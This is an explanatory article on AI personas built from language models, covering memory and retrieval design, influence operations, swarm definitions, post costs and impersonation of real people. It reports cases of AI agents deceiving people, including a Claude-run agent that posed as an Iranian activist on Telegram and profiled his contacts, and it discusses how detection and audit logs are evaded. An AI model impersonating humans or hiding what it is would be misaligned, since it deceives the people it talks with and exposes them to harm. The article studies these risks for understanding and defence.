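# AI-driven fake people: persuasion, misinformation and impersonation by personas built on language models

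## What an LLM-driven persona is

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a large amount of text to produce and respond to language. Its operator can give it a persona: a name, a history, opinions and a manner of speaking, which the model maintains as it writes. When connected to a social media account or messaging app, the model can talk with people who think it is human. People used false online identities for propaganda and fraud long before language models existed, but a person had to think up each reply. A model can now write the replies for as long as someone pays for the computing.

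In practice a persona of this kind needs an instruction that sets the identity, a store of memories, and tools for reading and posting.

### Instruction, memory and tools

An LLM retains nothing between calls. Each time, it receives a text called the prompt and writes a continuation, so everything that keeps the persona consistent has to be in the prompt. The identity usually goes into the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator writes and the other party to the conversation normally never sees. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), an overview of how developers build such systems, gives the example "You are a senior Python engineer who writes clear and well tested code." An operator can define a fictional person, such as a widow from Ohio, in a few similar lines.

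Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas for a simulated Twitter from answers to a US election survey. One is a married 32-year-old data analyst from California who voted for Joe Biden, likes wine tasting and podcasts, loves scientists and hates the National Rifle Association. Each persona had a private text, which was included in every call to the model but hidden from other personas, and a public biography of at most 140 characters, which others saw when deciding whom to follow. The private text affected the network more than the biography did. Deleting partisan statements from the biographies alone hardly changed the network, which had split almost completely along party lines, but deleting them from both texts moved it most of the way to integration.

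Software around the model gives it memory by saving what has happened and copying the useful parts into the next prompt. To use a tool, the model writes a command, such as one to fetch new replies or publish a post, and the software carries it out. An agent is an LLM that has tools and memory and can take many steps without a new instruction for each one.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, measured how much a written identity steers an agent's behavior. They ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post and humans may only watch. Four agents differed from a default agent only in the file that describes their character. The one told to speak rarely but with certainty averaged 9 words per contribution, while an eager explainer averaged 261 and the default agent 92. A deliberately quarrelsome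 agent used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default. Changing the underlying model but not the character moved the average length only between 92 and 216 words. Each condition had just one agent, so the exact figures mean little, but a gap between 9 and 261 words is hard to attribute to chance.

### The generative agents of 2023

The usual starting point for this kind of design is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which filled a simulated game town called Smallville with 25 characters, all run by gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT. Each character began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for instance, runs the pharmacy, loves his family, has a son who studies music theory, and discusses local politics with a colleague. The software split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each piece as one of the character's first memories.

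Whatever a character then did or witnessed went into its memory stream, a list of plain English sentences, each with the time of its creation and the time the software last looked it up. The stream soon outgrew what the model could take in at once, and a summary of the whole of it produced bland answers. So the researchers wrote a retrieval function, which scores every memory against the situation of the moment and puts only the top scorers into the prompt:

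score = *a*₁ × recency + *a*₂ × importance + *a*₃ × relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance as a whole number from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up) when the memory enters the stream. To measure relevance, the software turns the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the two texts are closer in meaning. The software then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so the score is the sum of the three rescaled values.

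Suppose someone on a forum asks Marta, an invented persona who is a retired nurse, what she did for a living. Three memories are candidates for retrieval, with invented similarity figures. Each cell shows the raw value before the arrow and the rescaled value after it.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta told a member that she nursed on a children's ward for thirty years | 200 | 0.367 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
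| Marta quarrelled with a neighbour over parking | 48 | 0.786 → 0.67 | 5 → 0.57 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 1.41 |
| Marta is making coffee | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |

The nursing memory ranks first although it is the least recent of the three. It goes into the prompt, and the model answers that Marta was a children's nurse. Without it, the model would have to make up a career, and might well make up a different one next week. If the question had been what Marta is doing right now, with similarities of, say, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 down the table, the coffee memory would have ranked first with 2.00 and the nursing memory last with 1.00. Retrieving a memory also makes it count as recent again, so a story that people keep asking about stays near the top.

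Park and colleagues added reflection because recalling raw observations was not enough. When the model had only those observations, it had a student, Klaus, choose to spend an hour with the dorm neighbour he passed most often but barely knew. Whenever the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the software gives the model the character's latest 100 memories and asks which three big questions they can answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes down conclusions with the evidence for them. The software adds these conclusions to the stream as new memories. With them available, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his devotion to research.

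Without a plan, a persona named Klaus ate lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one. The model therefore drafts a plan for each day in five to eight parts, divides those into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and revises the rest of the plan when the persona needs to react to something.

To test the design, the researchers had 100 people rank interview answers by how believable they were for the character. They turned the rankings into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. The full design scored 29.9, the version without reflection 26.9, the one without reflection or planning 25.6, and the one with no memory stream 21.2. Crowdworkers who wrote answers in character scored 23.0, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is a low bar. The test also did not measure whether anyone would mistake the software for a person. Still, the results are good evidence that memory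 contributes much to keeping a persona consistent.

The characters also passed news along. The researchers gave one of them, Isabella, the idea of a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew about it, and five of the twelve invited guests turned up. But one character confused her neighbour Adam Smith with the economist and credited him with *The Wealth of Nations*. Most were also too agreeable, and Isabella took on so many suggestions from others that her own interests drifted. That would be a serious flaw in a persona with an opinion to defend.

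A user could steer a character by posing as its "inner voice". When a user did this to instruct John Lin to run for mayor, he entered the race and told his wife and son. Nothing in the game showed his family that the idea had come from a user.

### The warnings, and what has become of the safeguards

Park and colleagues expected people to form parasocial relationships with such agents, meaning one-sided attachments like a viewer's to a television character. They asked that agents disclose what they are, which some legislatures have since required, and that developers prevent behaviour that is inappropriate in context, such as returning a confession of love. Disclosure only partly addresses this concern because, according to the researchers, people can become attached even when they know they are dealing with software.

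They also warned that generative agents could worsen the problems of deepfakes (synthetic or altered recordings of people doing or saying what they did not), misinformation and tailored persuasion. They proposed that platforms hosting agents keep an audit log of inputs and outputs, so that someone could detect abuse and intervene. They conceded that a log would not directly prevent abuse and would only raise the risk of exposure. They also thought the work involved might deter people who wanted to build such a system for harmful purposes, since theirs had taken about a year.

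OpenClaw, an open-source program that appeared in November 2025, lets people run a persistent agent on their own machine using a model such as Claude or ChatGPT. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) describes plain text files that hold the agent's name and tone, its principles, notes on its user, a long-term memory and daily logs. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), a scheduler wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a list of tasks, and on Moltbook the agent then checks the feed and may post. Agents in 2026 therefore act on live sites rather than in a simulated town. Their models also take in far more text at once, at least 128,000 tokens (word fragments) in Wilson and colleagues' study. Memory has become more specialised too. On *Emergence World* (2026), a research platform, each agent has a record of events, a diary that it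 writes and rereads, and a separate history of its dealings with every other agent, including the level of trust.

The audit log has a different problem. It assumes the host can see the agent's inputs. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that OpenClaw's configuration files sit on the owner's machine, where Moltbook can't reach them. The site receives the agent's posts but not its instructions. A company that supplies the model over the internet can see more, because the prompts pass through its servers. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, reports catching operations while people were still building them, and finds that these operations increasingly run from persistent memory files instead of individual prompts. But an operator can also download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and run it where no company keeps a log.

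### False messages and false speakers

Writers disagree about what misinformation means. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* uses the term for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm, and uses disinformation for falsehoods that people knowingly share to cause harm. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information regardless of intent, which makes disinformation, spread in order to deceive, one kind of misinformation. The wider definition is more practical for machine-written text because a reader can often check whether a post is false but can rarely find out what the person behind it wanted.

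Under either definition, the terms describe the message. A persona can mislead people about who is speaking even if its posts contain no false statements. For example, a hundred invented citizens may all cite the correct unemployment figures.

The remaining terms describe the speaker. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics, and it is covert when it hides who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) includes concealment of identity or intentions in its definition of covert operations, whereas Anthropic treats concealment as typical of influence operations in general. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a narrower term that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses to enforce its rules. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy applies the term to networks in which false identities are central and the operators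 use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An older version also required that the network primarily seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta has dropped that condition, and it applies the rule regardless of content or ideology. The definition also does not depend on whether a person or a model writes the posts, so it can cover a swarm, which is many AI personas with separate identities and one goal, as readily as an office of hired commenters.

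### When a persona deceives

Many personas deceive no one. People use them for character chat and interactive stories, the uses that *Staying In Character* (2026) addresses. Park and colleagues suggested using them in games and to rehearse job interviews and other difficult conversations. Social scientists try them as stand-ins for experimental subjects. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), each agent gets a role, such as leader or adviser, and a personality written as questions and answers, like an interview transcript. Researchers can also use interviews with real people to simulate those people. The stand-ins can be inaccurate. Michailidis and colleagues' full personas overstated the gap between warmth towards one's own party and towards the other by 15 points, on ratings from 0 to 100, compared with the survey respondents they were based on.

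The wording of a prompt does not distinguish these uses from fraud. One prompt in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026), a study of how well models stay in character, forbids the model to mention that it is an AI. A scammer could give the same instruction to a model running a fake dating profile. A persona becomes deceptive when it leaves people with a false belief about what it is or whom it serves. A chatbot that says it is an AI but hides that a ministry pays for its opinions is still deceptive. A campaign volunteer who lets a model draft replies under her own name is a harder case, because her readers know whose side she is on and are wrong only about who chose the words.

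*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's rule that Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another character. The word "sincerely" leaves room for fiction, since a user who has asked Claude to play a pirate does not want it to break character. But as worded, the rule protects whoever is in conversation with the model. If an operator requests ten comments and posts them under ten false names, the rule covers the operator, who already knows an AI wrote them, and not the people who read them, who are outside the conversation.

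## How such personas differ from bots, troll farms and deepfakes

Before language models, scripts could already post comments under many false names, though crudely, and paid staff could do it well. A scripted bot is an account that software runs by fixed rules. A troll account belongs to an invented person played by a paid worker, and a troll farm is an office of such workers. An LLM persona shares some features with bots, troll accounts and deepfakes.

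| | Scripted bot | Human-run troll account | Deepfake recording | LLM persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is false | How many people back a message | Who is speaking | What someone said or did | Who is speaking, and that a human is speaking at all |
| Can it answer back? | Only with preset replies | Yes, while the worker is on shift | No | Yes, at any hour |
| Does it remember? | No | Yes, as well as the worker does | No | Yes, if software stores and retrieves its past |
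| Cost of each extra copy | An account | An account and more wages | Almost nothing for the same file, new work for a new scene | An account, and from a fraction of a cent to a few cents a post |
| What gives it away | Repeated text, simple profiles, regular timing | Pasted text, stilted language | Traces of editing, conflict with other evidence | Links to other accounts, a sudden change in the account's history |

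Early bots were easy to spot. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) lists their simple profiles, repeated messages and obvious activity patterns, and *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) adds that they typically lacked interactivity and variety. Anyone who replied to one could quickly tell it was a bot. Trolls could hold a conversation, but many wrote in a foreign language and under a quota. Musser (2023) says in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* that they left clues such as text pasted across accounts, stilted phrasing and idioms translated word for word.

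A current model makes few of those mistakes. Wang and Lin (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, argue that LLM-driven accounts also break the assumptions of older detection software, for example that an account's behaviour stays steady over time. Researchers had already begun to look for coordination between accounts instead of judging each one alone, because sophisticated operations mixed automated accounts with human-run ones (*TeleTwin*, 2026). An account's past can also help with detection. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) gives the example of an account with six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. That pattern would expose someone who had bought an old account to look established.

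### The 2016 baseline

The best-studied troll operation was run by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation closely linked to the Russian government. Its accounts posed as Americans during the 2016 US presidential campaign. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses the IRA's Twitter activity as its example of influence before generative AI. As the paper summarises it, 1% of users saw 70% of the IRA's content, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

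The numbers come from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves between April and October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts, 1.2 billion in all, from every account these people followed, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as the IRA's.

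The study counted an exposure each time an IRA post appeared in a respondent's timeline, and 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures. This differs slightly from the summary, because it does not mean that this group saw 70% of what the IRA published. One per cent of the sample is only about 15 people, so I would not rely on the exact share. The broader pattern is more reliable: a tenth of respondents accounted for 98% of exposures, and strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline held about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

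Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views before the campaign with their views just before the election. People with more exposure did not move towards Donald Trump's positions on eight issues, or come to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated effect on the vote was 0.18 percentage points against Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points for him. That rules out a large effect among Twitter users but not a small one. The main analysis measured turnout only in combination with switching candidate and voting for a third party.

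The study has other limits, most of which Eady and colleagues point out. They could see which posts reached users' timelines but not which ones users read. They did not assign exposure at random, and comparing people with their earlier selves removes only differences that stay fixed. They relied on Twitter's own list of IRA accounts and did not analyse images or video. They also studied only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years. An operation can also work indirectly, and Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded.

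Schroeder and colleagues take the case to show that relying on human labour raises costs and limits pace and experimentation, though they do not blame the outcome on technical shortcomings alone. The data seem to me to be stronger evidence of a distribution problem. 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in respondents' timelines, so most of the accounts reached hardly anyone. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, mainly by ordinary users. Cheaper writing would have let the agency run more accounts, but it would not have found more people willing to share their posts.

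### Interactive and compositional deepfakes

A deepfake recording normally cannot respond to its audience. Horvitz (2022) observed in *On the Horizon* that deepfakes had so far been stand-alone productions, and predicted two kinds that would go beyond this.

An interactive deepfake impersonates someone live, for instance on a video call. Horvitz traces the idea to Face2Face, a 2016 prototype in which an ordinary PC tracked one person's face and made a politician on screen copy the expressions. A human can control such a fake throughout, or software can supply the greetings and nods while a human stands by to take over when the conversation gets difficult. Full automation looked limited in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, when Horvitz described the available dialogue systems as rudimentary but good enough to respond to a cue such as a call for a vote.

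LLMs have since removed much of that limit because they can supply the conversation, and a text persona doesn't need a face. Adding a voice is cheap. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, put live voice conversation at $0.05 a minute in November 2026.

A compositional deepfake is a plan that combines several fabricated recordings, staged events and real events into a false account of what happened. Horvitz calls such an account a synthetic history. The planner can backdate some pieces, try out versions on small groups and add material as people react. Horvitz gives an example of planting material in advance, although it involves no deepfake. In November 2021, a claim linking US-funded laboratories in Ukraine to bioweapons appeared in an obscure part of YouTube. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, ten news sites that Russia controlled or strongly influenced cited the claim as a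 known finding from the year before.

LLM personas can share features with both of Horvitz's categories of deepfake. They hold conversations, as interactive deepfakes do, and several years of posts about a job, a divorce and a bad knee can give an invented person a small synthetic history. But LLM personas don't need fake recordings, and deepfakes in either category don't have to involve an invented person.

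### What makes a group of personas a swarm

For Schroeder and colleagues, a malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinates towards shared goals while varying its tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses;
4. runs with minimal human oversight;
5. can operate across platforms.

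Most of this list would also describe a competent troll farm. Its workers keep up identities, share a goal, vary their wording and adjust when somebody argues back. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian troll farm, worked on both Facebook and Twitter. Memory and adaptation are a difference in kind from scripted bots, but the first, second, third and fifth parts differ only in degree from what human trolls do.

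The difference in degree could still be very large. Schroeder and colleagues project that one operator could run thousands of personas and, given enough feedback, millions of small tests of wording. Their fear that such groups of personas could fake a public consensus depends partly on this projection.

I think the fourth part marks the real break, but only in combination with the third. Scripted bots could run unattended and trolls could hold a conversation, but no earlier system did both. Schroeder and colleagues also say that agents might develop their own norms and division of labour. That would also be a new kind of automated propaganda, because investigators could no longer explain the group's behaviour by tracing its operator's commands.

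*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African countries, uses a looser definition. A swarm's identities need to be only partly persistent, and it needs only some autonomy and does not have to work across platforms. The paper also states that a high volume of content does not by itself make a swarm. According to the paper, the components are already emerging, but nobody has proven that fully autonomous, self-reinforcing swarms are in wide use. *On Capturing the Narrative* describes many current campaigns in which a model produces text in bulk and people select, edit and publish it. These campaigns don't meet the stricter definition, which requires minimal oversight, but some might meet the looser one.

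### Hard cases

If a paid commenter runs thirty accounts and has a model draft every post, but still decides who each invented person is, remembers the earlier arguments and chooses what to publish, the accounts are troll accounts with better prose. That label becomes harder to defend as the commenter does less. Someone who approves several hundred drafts an hour is hardly reading them, and if the software also stores the identities and memories, the accounts are effectively LLM personas.

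Suppose a model writes 10,000 different posts overnight and a script publishes them over the following month. No part of the system keeps track of what it posted or reads the replies, so this is a scripted bot. It lacks the first and third parts of the definition, however many posts it publishes. A search for repeated text would miss it because the posts all differ, but careless operation can still expose it. Musser notes that networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's stock refusal message, which suggests that nobody had checked the output.

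A labelled campaign avatar is a harder case for the definition. A party could run hundreds of avatars on several platforms that remember supporters and adapt to their questions, all of which say they are AIs working for the party. These could satisfy all five parts of the definition, since none mentions deception, and only the word "malicious" excludes them. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools used with clear disclosure and without impersonation might help people take part in civic life, for example by overcoming a language barrier. The definition would be clearer with a sixth condition, that the agents mislead people about who is speaking or for whom.

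If a real woman shares a deepfake video from her own account, however, there is no false speaker. Wei and colleagues separate attacks on content, such as a fabricated claim, from attacks on the social setting, such as invented commenters. This case belongs only to the first group. A search for fake accounts would not find her, but an influence operation could still benefit from her post, much as the IRA did from ordinary users' retweets.

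### What a post costs

Musser estimated the cost of human writing from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. Pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars, and writers produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. These figures give a cost of $0.06 to $1.91 a post, with an expected value of $0.44. Musser compared this with a 40-token post from GPT-4, which cost $0.0024 at 2023 prices.

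Writing the same 40 tokens now costs $0.0016 with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Pricing* listed at $40 per million output tokens in November 2026. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. The cost falls to $0.00002 with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model priced at $0.50 per million.

But the operator also pays for what the model reads. If the persona's prompt comes to 4,000 tokens, which is an assumption, the sums are:

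Haiku 5.5: 4,000 × $0.10/1,000,000 + 40 × $0.50/1,000,000 = $0.00042

Fable 5.2: 4,000 × $8/1,000,000 + 40 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.0336

Reading accounts for 95% of the cost in both cases. Musser's expected cost for a human-written post is about 1,000 times the cost of the Haiku post and 13 times that of the Fable post. The Fable post also costs 14 times as much as Musser's GPT-4 post, because a persona with a memory uses far more text than a single comment does. Caching can cut the Fable post's cost considerably, since Anthropic charges $0.20 instead of $8 per million tokens when Fable rereads recently stored text. Any reasoning the model writes before its answer would add to the cost. The wage figures are old and almost all Russian, so the ratios are only rough.

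Musser thought fully automatic campaigns unlikely in most cases in 2023 and also modelled a team in which a person reviews every draft:

cost per post = (human cost ÷ speed-up + model cost) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

If a human-written post costs $0.44, a reviewer works six times as fast as a writer (the middle of Musser's range), and three in every four drafts are usable, a post costs about $0.10 with Haiku and $0.14 with Fable. It would still cost about $0.10 if the model were free. These models therefore already provide most of the possible saving over human writing, and cheaper ones can add little as long as somebody approves each post. To cut the cost from ten cents to a twentieth of a cent, the operator has to remove the reviewer, as the fourth part of the swarm definition describes.

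### What stays expensive

Every persona needs an account, and most platforms ask for a code sent to a working phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025, vendors charged an average of $0.26 per code in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. One American code costs about as much as 600 posts written by Haiku. Many codes also fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

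The price of verifying an account does not depend on the price of computing. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses an older published price for verifying Google accounts, $140 per thousand codes, or 14 cents each. That is close to what American and British codes cost in 2025, though the services are too different to show a trend. Demand can push prices up. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. On these apps, the phone number shows which country an account comes from.

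A thousand American accounts cost a few hundred dollars, which is still not much of an obstacle. Keeping them running is harder, and Musser says maintaining a large set of accounts often costs more than producing the content. An operator can save money by using one phone number for several accounts, but the shared number then links them.

A new account also has no followers. Operators can buy an audience instead of building one. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) reports that 4,641 YouTube channels with a combined 823 million subscribers were listed on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts, for a total of $160.4 million, or about $195 per thousand subscribers. The channels may sell for less than the asking price, and their subscribers signed up for something else. Fake engagement is far cheaper. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 finding that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views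 or 200 fake comments, but fake views only help a message reach people if they lead the platform's ranking system to promote it.

Human attention is the remaining constraint. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, combined two survey experiments with a simulation of what it costs to get voters to engage. They estimated that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but judged the ordinary methods much easier to scale. Very little of the chatbot cost is for generating text. In their second experiment, the chatbot typically wrote about 280 words per conversation, which would cost less than two cents at Fable's output price. Even if it took twenty conversations to change one mind, the text would cost well under a dollar.

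A covert persona can avoid some of the expense by replying in threads that people already read, but it then reaches only the people reading those threads. Newer models may also persuade a larger share of the voters they talk to than the 2025 models did, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter, though the campaign would still have to get each voter to start talking.

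## Copying a real person

An invented persona only has to be consistent with itself, but a copy of a real person has to match someone other people already know. How hard that is depends on the audience. A clerk in a large company may know little more about the finance director than her face and voice. An old friend of hers on a messaging app doesn't see her or hear her, but knows how she writes, what she thinks about most things, and what the two of them argued about last summer.

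An impersonator can copy a person's face, voice, writing style, opinions and relationships, but seldom needs all five. A deepfake recording reproduces the face and voice. An LLM can copy writing style from old messages, and opinions from what the person has published or said in interviews. No one can fully copy a relationship, because it exists partly in the other person's memory, but a contact list and some old conversations may be enough for the model to continue it. A simulated person is a persona built from data about one individual and meant to answer as that individual would.

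### The activist on Telegram

In September 2026 Anthropic reported an operation, which it tracks as GTG-84006, that impersonated an Iranian activist. The operators had an AI agent running on Claude clone his personal Telegram account, and told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with people he knew.

To Anthropic's knowledge, these people did not realise that they were talking to an "AI-assisted account". That term could include an account where a human checked or edited the replies. As the supplier, Anthropic could see what the operators asked of Claude, but it would probably not have known if a contact grew suspicious and told a friend elsewhere.

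The operators used the conversations both to argue and to gather information. They had about 52,000 archived messages analysed to produce psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside the country by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. The impersonation accounts sent one fabricated breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

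Someone who believes he is writing to a fellow activist may say things he would never post in public. A file of such remarks is dangerous for a person in Iran with an arrest record, no matter who holds the file or whether the copy changed anyone's mind.

Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). The best evidence is that at least four of the people running the campaign work for official NCRI media outlets. They also referred regularly to the MEK's leadership, repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract", and sent material through an approval committee. One of them loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the agent's memory for the others to reuse.

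However, the accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. Anthropic thinks the tasks were probably assigned centrally but could not verify how much control anyone higher up had. The involvement of four employees is fairly good evidence linking the operation to the organisation's media staff, but weaker evidence linking it to the organisation's leaders.

Anthropic could not confirm how many real people engaged with the network's amplification accounts. It put the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts. The rating covers a network that includes television, radio and Instagram outlets, and a scale of public spread is a poor measure of private chats. Anthropic says the operation aimed, among other things, to recruit people inside Iran, but doesn't report that any contact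 joined, changed his views or gave away a secret.

Claude's rule against passing for a human clearly applies to this case, because the people Claude deceived were talking to it. The rule evidently did not prevent those conversations. Anthropic found the accounts through its own investigation and banned them.

### Faces and voices on calls

The same operation made talking avatars with Persian audio, but styled them as ordinary Iranians. Anthropic does not report that anyone cloned the activist's face or voice, which impersonation in a text chat does not require.

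Fraudsters who want a large payment often need to copy a real person. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam until they joined a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million.

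Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from existing recordings, although the case is often described as a live deepfake. According to the police, the figures on screen mostly gave orders, barely interacted with the employee, and ended the meeting abruptly. This was closer to playing a recording into a meeting than to the interactive deepfake that Horvitz predicted. It could work because a junior employee doesn't normally question the chief financial officer closely.

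With voice messages, an impersonator doesn't have to answer in real time. In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials, or their contacts. The impersonators tried to build rapport before seeking access to personal accounts. In a December 2025 update, the FBI said such activity dated back to 2023 and that the targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances.

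In June 2025, someone posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. According to a State Department cable, the impersonator contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two of them. Faking a voicemail takes only a script and a short sample of the person's voice. If the target replies by text, the impersonator no longer has to fake the voice, and a language model given the official's speeches could write the remaining messages, though public accounts do not establish whether one did in this case.

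### How well an interview predicts a person

It is harder to tell how well a model has copied someone's opinions than whether a cloned voice sounds right. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,052 Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*.

Each participant talked for two hours with an AI interviewer, which used a script sociologists had written for another project. The script began with the person's life story and went on to subjects such as race and policing, and the interviewer generated follow-up questions during the conversation. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate a participant, the software put the whole transcript into a prompt that told GPT-4o to imitate that person. GPT-4o had also written notes on the transcript beforehand in the roles of a psychologist, behavioural economist, political scientist and demographer, and the software added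 whichever notes suited the question.

The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and took a personality test. They also played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they did all of this again. People do not answer consistently, so the researchers divided each simulated person's accuracy by the participant's own:

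normalised accuracy = share of answers the simulation matched ÷ share the participant repeated two weeks later

On the General Social Survey, this was 68.85% ÷ 81.25%, or 0.85. The figures marked "about" below come from reversing this division using the published scores.

| Who answered | Answers that matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, two weeks later | 81.25% | 1.00 |
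| Simulation given the interview | 68.85% | 0.85 |
| Simulation given age, gender, race and political ideology | about 58% | 0.71 |
| Simulation given a paragraph the participant wrote | about 57% | 0.70 |
| Random guessing | 27.03% | about 0.33 |

A simulation with a score of 85% therefore still gave the wrong answer to 31 questions in every hundred. Random guessing would score a third of the marks. Four demographic facts were enough for a score of 71%, and two hours of conversation raised it by 14 points, or roughly 11 more correct answers per hundred questions.

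A copy with a score like this is still useful to an impersonator. The participants themselves changed nearly one answer in five within two weeks, so a friend who notices a contradiction has no strong reason to suspect a machine. An impersonator can also avoid subjects on which there is little data.

Less material can also be enough. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, normalised accuracy fell only to 0.79. When they replaced the transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking, it was 0.83. So a model can predict a person's opinions without copying how they speak, and someone who wants both also needs writing samples. The Iranian activist had written 8,400 posts. If they averaged ten words each, together they would be about thirteen times as long as the average interview. But he wrote them for the public on subjects he chose,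 without an interviewer asking about topics such as his childhood.

Results were weaker outside the attitude survey. On personality, the interview gave a normalised correlation of 0.80, not far above the 0.75 from a paragraph of self-description. In the economic games, which involved choices such as how much money to share with a stranger, the interview did not reduce the average error compared with the demographic facts.

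*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a framework for studying AI copies of personalities, calls the 85% score the strongest evidence available on whether a copy matches its target, but points out that the score only compares recorded answers. No judge talked with the copy or knew the person well, and there was no test over a longer time. The Telegram operation involved conversations with people who knew the activist, but nobody recorded how often they noticed something odd, so it is useless as an experiment.

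### Consent and access

A transcript of someone talking about family, money and politics for two hours is hard to anonymise. Park and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms, but told participants that complete anonymity was difficult and that later models might infer more from the same words. Participants can withdraw, and the researchers promised to do their best to honour such requests for 25 years.

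For other researchers, the 2024 paper proposed two levels of access. Anyone could see aggregated answers to fixed questions. Only those who passed a review could put new questions to the simulated individuals, and they would be subject to usage audits and have to agree not to use the simulations commercially. Restricting new questions makes sense because they can extract information that a fixed survey can't. If a stranger could ask a simulated woman from Ohio what would make her distrust her brother, a pseudonym would do little to protect the real woman.

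In a late 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers report that they have not released the interviews or the simulations. Academics can apply for the de-identified survey answers and the simulations' answers to the same questions. But the code for building simulated people from one's own data is public. The controls protect only the 1,052 people who gave interviews, not others whose words are publicly available, such as an activist who posts online.

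### Harder questions

*Generative Agent Simulations* tested the copies mostly on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) designed a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used simulated versions, which the industry calls "digital twins", of Americans who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, preferences and background. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and then gave the twins the same questions.

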